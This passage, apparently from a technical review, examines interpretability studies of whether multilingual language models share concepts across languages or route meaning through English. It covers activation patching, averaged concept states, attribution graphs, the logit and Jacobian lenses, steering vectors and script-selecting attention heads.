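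The researchers recorded the probability of four answers, one for each concept in each output language. They took synonyms from BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, and skipped any pair of concepts whose words could begin with the same token. The average probabilities over 200 pairs of prompts showed three stages.

| Layer of the replacement | Most probable answer | What came from the source prompt |
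|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "柠檬" (lemon, in Chinese) | Nothing |
| 12 to about 16 | "limone" (lemon, in Italian) | The language |
| From about 16 | "libro" (book, in Italian) | The language and the concept |

By layer 12, the state at the quotation mark contains the output language but not yet the concept. After the replacement, later attention steps still fetch the concept from the unchanged "citron", and the model expresses it in Italian. From about layer 16, the state also contains the concept, so the replacement transfers both. Before layer 12, the quotation mark seems only to show where the answer goes, because inserting a state from a prompt with the same layout but random words in random languages did no harm up to layer 11.

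This changes the language without changing the concept. To change the concept but not the language, the researchers intervened at an earlier position, the last token of the word to be translated. They replaced its hidden state from a chosen layer onward, because information about the concept moves to the quotation mark over several layers. Llama-2 then wrote the Chinese word for "book" if the replacement started by layer 15. With a later start, the information about "citron" had already reached the quotation mark.

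This result counts against strictly separate machinery, but it is consistent with a milder version. Llama-2 might store "Buch" in a German code and have a dedicated German-to-Chinese translator that would start working as soon as the German state arrived. The model would then need one translator for every ordered pair of languages, which engineers had hoped to avoid by using an interlingua.

### One concept averaged over five languages

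Dumas and colleagues designed another test to separate these possibilities. Suppose the hidden state for a concept $C$ in language $\ell$ is the sum of a part for the concept, $z_C$, and a part for the language, $z_\ell$. The average over $k$ languages is then

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

Averaging states across languages preserves a shared concept component $z_C$ and blends only the language parts. If each language had a separate code, there would be no shared component to preserve. For example, if the states for "book" in five languages had equal length and were at right angles to one another, their average would have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ with each of them and less than half their length. A model translating from French would then receive a blend of five codes, none of them French, and its answer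 should get worse.

The researchers averaged the states for a concept over prompts for translating from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and inserted the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt. This made the right Chinese word more probable than inserting a state from a single language pair did. Averaging over five different sets of examples for the same language pair gave no such increase, so the variety of languages mattered. Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen-1.5-7B, Llama-2-70B and Aya-23-8B showed the same improvement. Llama-2-7B could also write a dictionary-style definition of a concept from its averaged state, about as well as from the word itself.

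The prediction that separate codes would fail is plausible but not certain. Separate mechanisms for translating German, Spanish and Russian into Chinese would each receive a weakened input, but they would all favour the same Chinese word, so the model might still answer correctly. An improvement would be harder to explain. Another weakness is that Chinese was both one of the five source languages and the answer language, so a fifth of the average came from the Chinese word itself.

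Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, closed that gap. They used EuroLLM-1.7B, a model trained mainly on European languages, and excluded English and both languages of the target prompt from the average. They tested 256 pairs of nouns at 26 checkpoints and counted an answer as correct only if the whole word was right. From early in training, the model produced the inserted concept at least as accurately as it translated that word normally for most language pairs.

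They also read the outputs and found that some of the gain did not come from better translation. The French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". EuroLLM normally chose "avocado", but with the averaged state it chose "attorney", the answer in the test set. It also stopped copying the French "tour" unchanged into English and wrote "tower". Averaging removes a second meaning that a word has in only one language. This is consistent with a shared code, because averaging can bring out a common meaning only if the states have one, but it makes the improvement weaker evidence of translation ability.

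For the rarest French and Spanish words, the model produced more wrong English translations with the averaged states than without them, so the shared representation is apparently less reliable for uncommon concepts. Both studies used only nouns that have translations in every language tested. Dumas and colleagues mention the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, as an example of the kind of word they did not study. Their test would be hard to run on it because it has no equivalents in other languages to average.

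### Whether the language comes first

In Llama-2, the output language entered the final hidden state before the concept did. *Language Defaults Before Content* complicates this order. The researchers used whole sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the state at the last prompt token from the good run into the bad one. As controls, they inserted the state from a different sentence or the average state over many sentences, neither of which could supply the right content.

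When the good run translated into English, every kind of inserted state switched Gemma-3-4B's output to English at layers 15 and 16, whichever sentence it came from. At layer 17, the state from the right sentence began to work better than the one from a different sentence. Switches to other languages mostly began at layers 22 to 24. Switches between closely related languages were rare, with at most 12% of outputs changing between Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish. In Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, the English default also came first, followed by the content and then the final language.

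An English default cannot explain why Llama-2 answered in Italian, so the order in which language and content enter the final position probably depends on the model, the task and how different the languages are. In all the studies, the two enter at different layers, which makes it possible to change one without the other.

The same paper includes a reading test with four options per question. Inserting the state from a run in which the model had correctly answered the same question in another language gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. A state from a different question never did better than about chance. These results may not show that content crosses between languages, because the answers were the letters A to D in every language and the inserted state may have contained little more than the letter.

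### The opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese

Translating a noun requires a model to express the same concept in another language. Lindsey and colleagues studied a task in which the model has to change the concept. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and it answered with the word for "big" in each language. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how features strengthen or weaken one another as the model produces its answer.

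The three graphs had much the same structure. Features for smallness and for antonyms led to features for largeness, while other features tracked the language of the prompt and selected the right word. Of the 27 features that the researchers grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified graphs, so a feature can be active in all three languages but matter more in some than in others.

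Lindsey and colleagues divided the computation into an operation (find the opposite), an operand ("small") and a language, and replaced the features for each part in turn.

| Part | Where its features are | Replacement | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Middle layers, at the last token | Synonym features from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | Early layers, at "small", "petit" or "小" | Heat features from an English prompt about "hot" | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
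| Language | First few layers, at the last token | Features that detect another language | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

The operation and operand swaps are the best evidence here for a representation shared across languages, because features from English prompts worked on French and Chinese prompts. As expected, the synonym swap also weakened the features for saying "large" and left features at earlier stages unchanged.

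However, the synonym swap only worked when the features were unnaturally strong. The researchers set the synonym features to six times their activation in the English prompt, which ordinary text would probably never produce. The result therefore shows that the later layers can use these features, but not how much they normally do. Still, the answer switched from antonym to synonym at about four times the normal activation in all three languages. If the features were part of English-specific processing, French and Chinese should have needed higher activation.

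The graphs also left out how attention heads come to read from particular earlier positions. Each attention step has several heads working in parallel, and the method takes where each one reads as given. The antonym features seem to work partly by changing where the heads read, so the graph could show that "small" led to "large" but not why. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a weakness of their method, and report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

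Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, went back to the French prompt to fill in this step. The score a head gives to an earlier position $k$ when it reads from position $q$ depends on both hidden states. Writing each state as a sum of features splits the score into one term for every pair of features:

$$s_{qk} = h_q^\top W h_k \approx \sum_{i,j} f_i(q)\, f_j(k)\; v_i^\top W v_j$$

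Here $W$ is a matrix belonging to the head, $f$ is a feature's activation and $v$ is its direction. The formula leaves out a constant and the part of each state that the features don't capture. The largest terms indicate why the head reads from that position.

The researchers found that a small set of heads turned "small" into "large", and that the "opposite" features at the position from which the heads attend helped direct them. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model stopped predicting "grand" and instead predicted "petit" or near-synonyms such as "faible" (weak). This supports the original account of the French circuit but does not establish that the same heads make this change in English and Chinese.

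### Word order without the language

The answers in these experiments were single words, so grammar hardly mattered. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) tested whether word order is part of the language signal or separate from it. French puts most adjectives after the noun, while Dutch puts them before it. A model translating "I saw the green car" into French should follow "J'ai vu la" with "voiture" (car). A model translating "I saw the red chair" into Dutch should write "rode" (red) before the noun.

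The researchers ran Llama-3-8B on a Dutch prompt and a French prompt, then copied the state at the last token from the Dutch run into the French run. The prompts differed in word order, language and content, so they could tell from the model's next word which of these the copied state carried.

| Layer of the replacement | Next word | What came from the Dutch prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before 14 | "voiture" (car, in French) | Nothing |
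| From 14 | "verte" (green, in French) | The word order |
| From 17 | "groene" (green, in Dutch) | The word order and the language |
| From 19 | "rode" (red, in Dutch) | Everything |

At layer 14, the model has determined that an adjective comes next, but not which language it will be in. The study covered three models and three kinds of word order: adjectives and nouns, verbs and objects, and modal verbs such as "has to". The stages occurred in this order in eight of the nine combinations of model and word order.

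That count somewhat overstates the evidence. In mGPT, which was trained on a balanced mix of languages, inserting the other word order alone raised the probability of the matching word by at most 0.02. Without mGPT, the sequence held in five of six cases, and even there inserting word order alone raised the probability by only 0.05 to 0.10. Switching the language as well raised it by 0.11 to 0.52. On 27 natural sentences, word order and language peaked at the same layer in Llama-3.

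The signal at layer 14 may also be simpler than "syntax" suggests. It could just indicate which word of the English sentence to translate next. That would explain "green", because the model would not yet have retrieved the concept and later layers would take it from the French prompt's own source sentence.

In Llama-3 and Aya Expanse, another Cohere model, a single attention head had a large influence on word order. The researchers replaced its output with an average taken from translations into another language. The predictions stayed about the same if that language had the same word order as the original target language. Otherwise, they shifted toward the other part of speech, but not toward the other language. The shifts were small, since the intervention changed only one head, and they did not appear when German was the original target language. The head's outputs for languages with the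 same word order were not especially similar, so it seems to perform the same function across languages without using a single shared vector for "adjective first".

When Llama-3 translated "den roten Apfel" (the red apple) from German into French, the logit lens decoded its middle layers to "apple" before the French word appeared. When it translated from French into German, they decoded to "red". The English words followed the word order of the target language. A model that first composed an English phrase and then translated it word by word would have started with "red" both times.

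### Verb endings that only English needs

*The Same but Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared a grammatical task that works the same way in English and Chinese with one that does not. In the shared task, the model reads that Susan and Mary went to a bar, and has to complete "Susan gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier research found that GPT-2 does this with three groups of attention heads. One detects the repeated name, another directs attention away from it, and the third copies the remaining name.

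BLOOM-560M preferred the right name in 100% of English cases and 95% of Chinese ones. The researchers counted how often each attention head contributed substantially in 50 examples per language. These counts had a correlation of 0.72 between English and Chinese, compared with 0.48 between this task and an unrelated one in English, so the heads the model used depended more on the task than on the language. Further interventions indicated that most of the important heads had the same role in both languages.

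Similar circuits do not always mean that two languages share a representation, though. Zhang and colleagues found nearly the same steps in GPT-2, which was trained on English, and in a Chinese model with the same architecture. The two models share no weights, so they must have reached the solution independently. In BLOOM, one set of heads handles both languages, which is stronger evidence of sharing. The task also provides little evidence about meaning, because a model can copy a name without representing anything about the person.

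The other task was to complete sentences such as "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", where English needs "walked" but the Chinese verb stays the same. This test used Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct and 62 verbs. One group of heads promoted the verb from the earlier sentence, along with related words. Removing them lowered the correct verb by an average of 142 places in the English ranking and lowered Chinese verbs by 202. Two other heads favoured past-tense words and were often active on the English task but not the Chinese one. Removing those two raised English present-tense verbs by an average of 83 places.

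The clearest difference was in the last few feed-forward steps. When the researchers removed these, the share of English cases in which Qwen preferred the past tense to the present fell from 97% to 47%, and the share in which it ranked the right verb first fell from 58% to 18%. In Chinese, the share with the right verb first barely changed, from 25% to 24%, although it had less room to fall because Qwen was already getting most of the Chinese cases wrong. When the right English verb was "visited", the top predictions now included "visit", "visits" and two Chinese words for visiting. Qwen apparently still had the right concept, but had lost the steps that turn it into the right English form.

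Even for the past-tense heads, the most strongly promoted words included Chinese verbs with "了", a particle that marks a completed action. These heads seem to represent something like pastness in both languages, but the model mainly needs it in English.

### What the languages share

Two other studies found language and meaning in different components. *Translation Heads* (2026) reports little overlap between the attention heads that choose the target language and those that preserve meaning. Disabling the language heads caused language errors, and disabling the meaning heads caused meaning errors. Vectors built from the meaning heads worked for other language pairs with little loss. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a model answered questions about shapes in images. Replacing the output of 16 language heads changed the language of the answer in 95.3% of cases and never changed the shape.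 Replacing the output of the heads that carried the shape never changed the language.

The claim that these models use entirely separate machinery for each language is therefore no longer credible, at least for common nouns and simple relations such as "opposite of". The models use shared components to represent the concept and the operation to perform on it, and to carry out some grammatical procedures that the languages have in common. They use more language-specific components to choose a language, produce its words and add endings that other languages lack. Word order falls in between, because the same attention head can help set it for several languages that need different orders.

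The evidence against an English pivot is much weaker. The English words that follow French word order are evidence against a pivot through complete English phrases, but not against one that translates word by word. Körner and colleagues also inserted states from a task in which EuroLLM only copied English words. If meaning passed through English words, these states should have been the cleanest source of a concept. But for answers in Chinese and Russian, they worked no better than averages that contained no English, and sometimes worse.

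## Interventions that show a special role for English

Languages can share most of a model's internal components and still have unequal roles. If their roles were equal, a vector built from English text should change a Dutch sentence no better than one built from Dutch text. Studies that make comparisons like this mostly find that English has a special role, but they don't settle whether it shapes the concepts themselves or only the words the model produces by default.

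### Nouns decode to English, articles mostly don't

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) applied the logit lens to four large models as they wrote freely in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. Most earlier studies had used single words with one correct answer. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, its middle layers decoded to "water", "lake" and "sun" before it wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil". The small words "du" and "le" did not appear in English first. In a Dutch sentence, "growing" appeared several tokens before the model wrote "kweken" (to grow), so the model may plan some words ahead in a form that decodes to English.

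The researchers had each model write 720 sentences. For every word, GPT-4o looked for a match among the English words the lens returned and graded it from 1 to 5. Grades of 4 (a close synonym) or higher counted as a match. Nouns and verbs often had an English match, but prepositions, articles and conjunctions seldom did in Llama-3.1 and Aya-23.

Grammar is a better explanation for this split than the lens's bias toward common tokens. A lake is the same thing in any language, but the choice between "le" and "la" only arises in French. The bias does not easily explain the split, since "the" is far more common than "lake". Both the split and the earlier finding that the decoded English words follow French word order are evidence against the idea that the model composes a whole English sentence and then translates it.

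For Mandarin, the share of words with an English match was 71% in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. Mandarin gives the cleanest figures because none of its words is spelled like its English translation, whereas "water" is both Dutch and English. These shares are probably too high, since the lens returns words from dozens of layers and the grading was generous. The instructions to GPT-4o included an example in which "how" counted as a match for the Dutch "waarop" ("on which").

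Schut and colleagues suggest that more multilingual or larger models decode to English less often. Size is the weaker explanation, because Aya-23 decoded to English least despite being half the size of Llama-3.1. Tokenization does not explain the ranking. Gemma-2 has single tokens for 50 of the 64 Mandarin words on the test list and Mixtral has them for none, yet the two models decoded to English almost equally often.

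### English steering vectors work best

The same team then tried to make the models write about a chosen topic. For each of 72 words, such as "animal", they had ten sentences in each language containing the word. They averaged the hidden states for these ten sentences, subtracted the average for a contrasting set, and added the difference to the model's hidden states while it completed an open-ended prompt. They also added a second vector to push the output toward the intended language. They counted an attempt as successful if the completed sentence contained the target word and did not degenerate into stuttering.

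Vectors from English sentences generally worked better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. They were also the least sensitive to the choice of layer. Schut and colleagues argue that vectors from all languages would have worked about equally well if the models used a universal concept space, and conclude that the models choose their content words in a space close to English.

However, an English vector could also work better because it is a cleaner estimate of a language-independent concept. Ten sentences is a small sample, and the models were trained on far more English than Dutch. Llama-3.1 also splits the English test words into 1.39 tokens on average and the Dutch ones into 2.09, so the meaning of a Dutch word may be spread over more positions. If this explanation is right, the advantage should shrink as the number of sentences grows. The advantage also varies between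 studies. Wu and colleagues found that English vectors worked about as well as Spanish or Chinese ones, and Körner and colleagues got equally good translations from averaged states that contained no English.

In another experiment, the team gave models a weighted average of their hidden states for "the capital of Canada" in English and in Dutch. If the two languages share a representation of Ottawa, it should survive the averaging, as in the test by Dumas and colleagues. The models answered about as accurately as they did in each language separately, and the language of the answer changed with the mixture, but they tended to answer in English. That tendency concerns the choice of output language, which may be separate from how the models represent Ottawa.

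### English as the default output

Lindsey and colleagues report that, in the circuit Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to produce opposites, the features for largeness are shared between languages but connect more directly to English output words. French and Chinese words depend more on an additional step, in which language-specific features turn the concept into a French or Chinese word. English is therefore the model's default output language, although the circuit is otherwise largely shared.

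This would explain why the logit lens finds so much English. The lens skips the layers that perform the additional step, so a language-independent concept of largeness would still decode to "large" if its strongest direct connection were to that word. The English readout would then show what the model would output if it stopped at that layer, but would not accurately describe what the model is representing.

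On this account, damage to language-specific components should hurt other languages more than English. This fits Wong and colleagues' finding that English, unlike other languages, was hardly affected by the removal of its own features. The additional step should also be near the end of the model. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* reports that changing a small set of language features in the final layers was enough to change the output language.

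### The Jacobian lens

A method that takes the later layers into account became available in July 2026, when Anthropic researchers introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from a small change to the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and ask how it changes the final hidden state there and at every later position $t'$. A Jacobian is the matrix that records these effects. They average it over positions and over 1,000 varied texts:

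$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)}\right]$$

To read a hidden state, they multiply it by this matrix before applying the unembedding matrix:

$$P_\ell^{J} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, as if the later layers changed nothing. The J-lens corrects for changes of coordinates between layers. It also includes words that the model might say later, while the logit lens concerns only the next token. Unlike the tuned lens, the J-lens is not trained to match the model's final prediction.

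Each row of $UJ_\ell$ is a direction for one word, called the word's J-lens vector. Researchers can test a vector's effect by adding or removing it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested adding these vectors in 19 language models. In 18 of them, adding a word's vector halfway through the model made that word rank first among 1,500 candidates for 92–100% of the words tested.

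In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens gives readable results from about a third of the way through the layers until shortly before the end. Only about 25 vectors are clearly active at a time, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in the hidden states. But Gurnee and colleagues found that this small part carries much of the model's unspoken reasoning. They tested 90 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as a country that the prompt only describes. Swapping this small part of the representation changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for swapping the much larger remainder.

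*Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that the J-lens still works mainly one token at a time, so it can miss a concept that has no single-token name.

### From "big" to "long" in Chinese

The researchers asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of "小" (small), a question from the earlier work on antonyms, and it answered "大" (big). In the middle layers, the J-lens returned the English words "big", "bigger" and "Chinese" alongside the Chinese answer.

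They then swapped the English words for others. Any hidden state can be written as

$$h = a\,v_{\text{big}} + b\,v_{\text{long}} + r$$

where $v$ stands for a J-lens vector and $r$ is at right angles to both vectors. Exchanging the two amounts gives

$$h' = b\,v_{\text{big}} + a\,v_{\text{long}} + r$$

and leaves everything else in place. When the researchers exchanged "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" in this way, Claude's answer changed from "大" to "长" (long).

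In the work on Llama-2, "flower" could have been a by-product that later layers did not use to produce "花", but in this example at least, later layers use the direction that decodes to "big" when they produce a Chinese word. Gurnee and colleagues write that the model "in some sense" thinks in English and separately represents which language to translate into.

The direction may not be specific to English, though. If the texts used to compute $J_\ell$ are mostly English, a language-independent concept of bigness will raise "big" more often than "大", and the J-lens will label it "big". *Sparse Readout Prism* found that the language of those texts does affect the result. Exchanging two language-independent directions with English labels would also turn "大" into "长", so English as a default output and English as a pivot predict this outcome equally well. A harder test would remove "big" without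 replacing it and compare the damage with that from removing "大".

### From Spanish to French, in reports only

A second experiment used eight passages, none of which mentioned the language it was in. For a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped the J-lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French" while Claude read the accompanying question.

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
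| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway, after the insertion of a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

The J-lens returned "Spanish" about equally often in every kind of task, but the word affected the answer only when Claude had to name the language or reason from it. So Claude seems to have at least two representations of a text's language, one for answering questions about the language and another for writing in it. The two neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness inspired the work see the same division that they expect in people, where routine processing continues without access to what a person can report (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *External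 commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*).

The experiment's design may exaggerate the contrast. The researchers changed only the states at the question, so Claude could still pick up Spanish from the passage when it continued the text. But Claude had the same access to the passage when it said the passage was in French, so the difference between the tasks still needs an explanation.

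The experiment limits what a J-lens readout can establish about the role of English. English words in the middle layers may describe the concepts a model reasons with but reveal little about how it produces fluent Spanish. Translation differs from continuation in this respect. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position over a band of layers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 became much worse at translation than the smaller Haiku 4.5, although its sentiment classification hardly suffered. The researchers removed vectors for words of any language, so this does not show that translation depends on the English ones.

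### Longer vectors and overlapping translations

Anthropic invited outside reviews of the J-lens paper, including one by Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda (2026) finds the main claims convincing but worries that the multilingual results could be spurious in two ways.

The first worry is about the length of the vectors. A word's score depends on the length of its row in the unembedding matrix as well as on the angle to the hidden state:

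$$z_t = \lVert u_t \rVert\,\lVert h \rVert \cos\theta_t$$

English tokens may have slightly longer rows because they are more common. If "大" scores 20 and "big" is at the same angle but has a row 10% longer, "big" scores 22, which makes it about seven times as probable ($e^2 \approx 7.4$). A longer row makes a negative score even lower, but researchers don't notice this because they look only at the top of the list.

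This is a serious problem for readouts and could explain part of the English that every lens returns. It does not explain the swap, which exchanges two pairs of English words, because a difference in length between English and Chinese vectors would not turn "big" into "long".

The second worry does apply to the swap. Nanda expects the vectors for a word and its translation to point in similar directions and to differ mostly by a component for the language. If "long" and "长" have a cosine of 0.6, for example, a push along "long" is also a push 60% as large along "长". The swap might then edit the Chinese answer directly, without an intermediate step in English.

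Gurnee and colleagues tested a related possibility on factual questions. Claude answers "8" when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and swapping the vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" changes the answer to "6". If the "spider" vector worked only because it overlapped with the one for "8", this swap should take effect at the same depth as swapping "8" for "6" directly. Across their questions, swapping the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17% earlier than swapping the answer. This result may not carry over to translations such as "big" and "大", whose vectors are likely to overlap much more. Running the same comparison on those translations would answer the objection directly.

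The steering results of Schut and colleagues also give some evidence that English has a special role. English vectors worked better than Dutch ones, but they should have worked less well if their effect came only from their overlap with the Dutch vectors. This is suggestive at most, because the vectors differed in how cleanly they were estimated, and that difference could hide the expected weakening.

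Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia also repeated the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight Chinese model. They included the Chinese token for the intermediate concept as a baseline, which is the right comparison for testing the overlap objection, and report that the multilingual result held up for both reading and swapping. On factual questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. Nanda suspects that pairs such as France and Paris were too closely related, so overlap can evidently produce this kind of effect. He still thinks that Claude represents things in English by default, and suspects that Chinese models use a mixture of Chinese and English.

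In the same replication, the J-lens returned Chinese tokens when Qwen read an ambiguous English sentence, such as a line that might be prose or verse. The tokens meant "what does this mean" or "this sentence", and would not be expected if Qwen defaulted to English. Steering against them made Qwen less likely to recognise a pun or keep up a rhyme, although it is hard to rule out that the steering simply disrupted the model. Nanda attributes the Chinese tokens to Qwen's vocabulary, which has single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, and suspects that models without such tokens have the same concepts but that the J-lens cannot find them. If so, the language that the lens returns depends partly on which language has a single token for the concept.

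### English before the target language

Activation patching avoids some of these problems because it copies whole hidden states and does not need a vector for any word. In the translation experiments of *Language Defaults Before Content*, the English default came first in all three models, even in Qwen, which comes from a Chinese company.

| Layer at which the copied state first changes | Gemma-3-4B (34 layers) | Qwen3.5-9B (32 layers) | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) |
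|---|---|---|---|
| The output to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| The content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| The output to a closely related language | 24 | 28 | 24 |

At layer 16 of Gemma, adding a fixed vector worked as well as copying the state from the right sentence. The vector was the average difference between the two kinds of prompt. Depending on the language pair, 68–94% of the outputs were in English.

The researchers group English with other widely used Latin-script languages as early targets. Later switches succeeded less often, in at most 44% of cases between Khmer and Chinese and 8% between Ukrainian and Russian. Latin script does not guarantee an early switch, since the choice between Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish also came late.

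Patching shows that when a model is prompted to translate into English, the output language is already set in the middle layers. The claim that English is also the default on the way to other languages relies more on the logit lens, which showed common English words in the middle layers when the target was Nynorsk. The objection about longer vectors applies to the logit lens evidence.

A search for the features that cause the early switch found none sufficient to produce it. The 50 most relevant features accounted for 80% of the difference between English and other targets at layer 13, but only about half at layers 15 and 16, where the switch happens. Removing features for the original language and adding English ones produced English in at most 5% of outputs, while copying whole states did so in 76–97%. A different sparse autoencoder might find better features. But if the model produces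 English by default, there may be no compact English signal to find.

### Latin script as a substrate

The special role of English may come partly from its alphabet. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) studied transliteration, where a model writes the same word in a different script. When Llama-2-13B rewrote the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, its middle and upper layers decoded to "ka", "adu" and "va". These are pieces of the Malayalam word "kaduva" in Latin letters and are unrelated to the English word "tiger". Similar fragments appeared when models from the Llama and Aya families transliterated words into Arabic, Telugu, Cyrillic and Greek script.

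A readout like this has the usual weakness that short Latin fragments are common tokens, so the researchers also intervened on the hidden states. They took Hindi and Arabic sentences written in both their native scripts and Latin letters, averaged the difference in hidden states between the two versions, and added it at every layer. This vector usually moved text in other non-Latin scripts, including Cyrillic, Greek and Thai, into Latin letters. The reverse vector seemed to represent only "not Latin" rather than a particular script. It sometimes moved Polish into Cyrillic, Indonesian into Thai script and French into Arabic script.

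They then looked for the attention heads that determine the script in Llama-3.1-8B. When they replaced the outputs of five heads in the later layers throughout the answer, every romanised Hindi answer changed to Devanagari. Replacing them only at the first word worked in 36% of cases, and replacing only the three strongest heads had no effect. The same replacement in the other direction, from Devanagari to Latin script, worked in 77% of cases. Many heads each contributed slightly to producing Latin script, and no small group stood out.

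Heads identified using Hindi or Arabic also controlled the script in most of five other languages, including Russian and Greek. Gurgurov and colleagues conclude that the model relies on a small set of heads to write in non-Latin scripts and otherwise defaults to Latin script. This resembles Anthropic's account in that everything except the default requires an additional step.

English was the easiest language to switch to in the patching experiments, but Latin, the fallback script, was harder to switch to than Devanagari. A likely reason is that romanised Hindi is much rarer in training text than English. Suppressing Devanagari does not teach the model how to spell Hindi in Latin letters.

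When the researchers silenced the ten most important heads instead of replacing their outputs, 20% of answers to prompts in native script came out in Latin letters. None of the answers to romanised prompts changed to native script. This is the most direct sign of a default, although the other 80% stayed in native script, so the model must have other ways of producing non-Latin scripts. The researchers measured success by the script of the answer, which would count English as Latin, so the 20% could reflect a default to English as easily as a default to the Latin alphabet.

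## Models trained without English and models trained on one language

Models such as Llama-2 and LLM-jp differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show whether a model favours English because of English's share of the training text. The same is true of OLMo-2 and Apertus, which Bayazit and colleagues followed through training. Several groups have therefore trained sets of models, all much smaller than Llama-2, for controlled comparisons.

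### Four languages and no English

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained nine models on mixtures of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. Four had 12 layers and 177.6 million parameters and were trained on web text. Another four had 4 layers and 68.5 million parameters and were trained on short stories translated into all five languages. Within each group, English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the text, and the other languages split the rest evenly. The ninth model had 12 layers and was trained on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. The tokenizers were trained on equal amounts of text in each of the five languages, so an English-heavy vocabulary cannot explain the results.

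The researchers found features with a cross-layer transcoder, the relative of the sparse autoencoder that Lindsey and colleagues used on Claude. It reads the hidden state that enters a feed-forward step and predicts, as a sum of a few features, what this step and all later ones will add. For each feature $f$, the researchers counted how many passages in each language activated it and converted the counts into shares $p_l$. The feature's multilingual score is the entropy of these shares, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

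$$H(f) = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l} p_l(f)\,\log p_l(f)$$

A feature scores 0 if it is active only on French, 0.43 if it is active equally often on French and German, and 1 if it is active equally often on all five languages.

In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the first layers, rose sharply in the middle and fell again toward the output, whether English made up 20% or 90% of the training text. The 4-layer models had similar scores in every layer, so the pattern probably appears only in models with enough layers. The model trained without English showed the same rise and fall as the 12-layer models, with a peak at layers 5 and 6.

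A model therefore doesn't need English to develop features that several languages share. Harrasse and colleagues go further and call the shared space "a fundamental architectural property". They report only one curve for this model and tested only one type of network, which is limited evidence for such a broad claim.

We also can't tell from the curve whether the model trained on 90% English favours English, because translating internally into English would produce the same high scores as using a language-neutral code. The feature overlap in Claude is ambiguous in the same way.

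The paper's first version, from November 2025, described pivot-language representations. The February 2026 revision describes shared representations instead, although the word "pivot" still appears in places. The new wording fits the data better because the score measures how many languages activate a feature, not which language's words the feature resembles.

Two other analyses in the paper bear on that resemblance. One compared the directions of features that contributed to a correct answer with the unembedding rows for the answer in the prompt's language and for its English translation. It found no systematic bias toward English at any training mixture, which is surprising for the model trained on 90% English, given how strongly Llama-2 decodes to English. This is some evidence that a large share of English in the training data does not by itself produce an English readout, though it comes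 from a small set of example prompts.

The other analysis points the opposite way, but its result is not usable evidence until someone resolves a contradiction in the paper. The researchers listed the features specific to each language and reported that the overlap between the other languages' lists and the English one rose from about 77% in the model with 20% English text to 84% in the one with 90%. This would suggest that more English text draws the other languages toward English. But the paper counts a feature as specific to French only if at least half of the passages that activate it are French. A feature could be on both the French and the English list only if its passages were exactly half French and half English, so the overlap should be close to zero, and either the definition or the figures must be wrong.

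### Late features that select the language

Because the middle layers are shared across languages, something else must determine the output language. In the model with 20% English, Harrasse and colleagues found a small number of late-layer features that were active on 50–100% of the tokens in one language. They were inactive mainly at the start of a passage, where the language may not yet be clear. These features identify the language through a roughly linear calculation from the tokens themselves and features in the early layers. On prompts such as "Autumn, Winter, Fall, and Spring are the four", suppressing one language's features and activating another's changed the language of the output.

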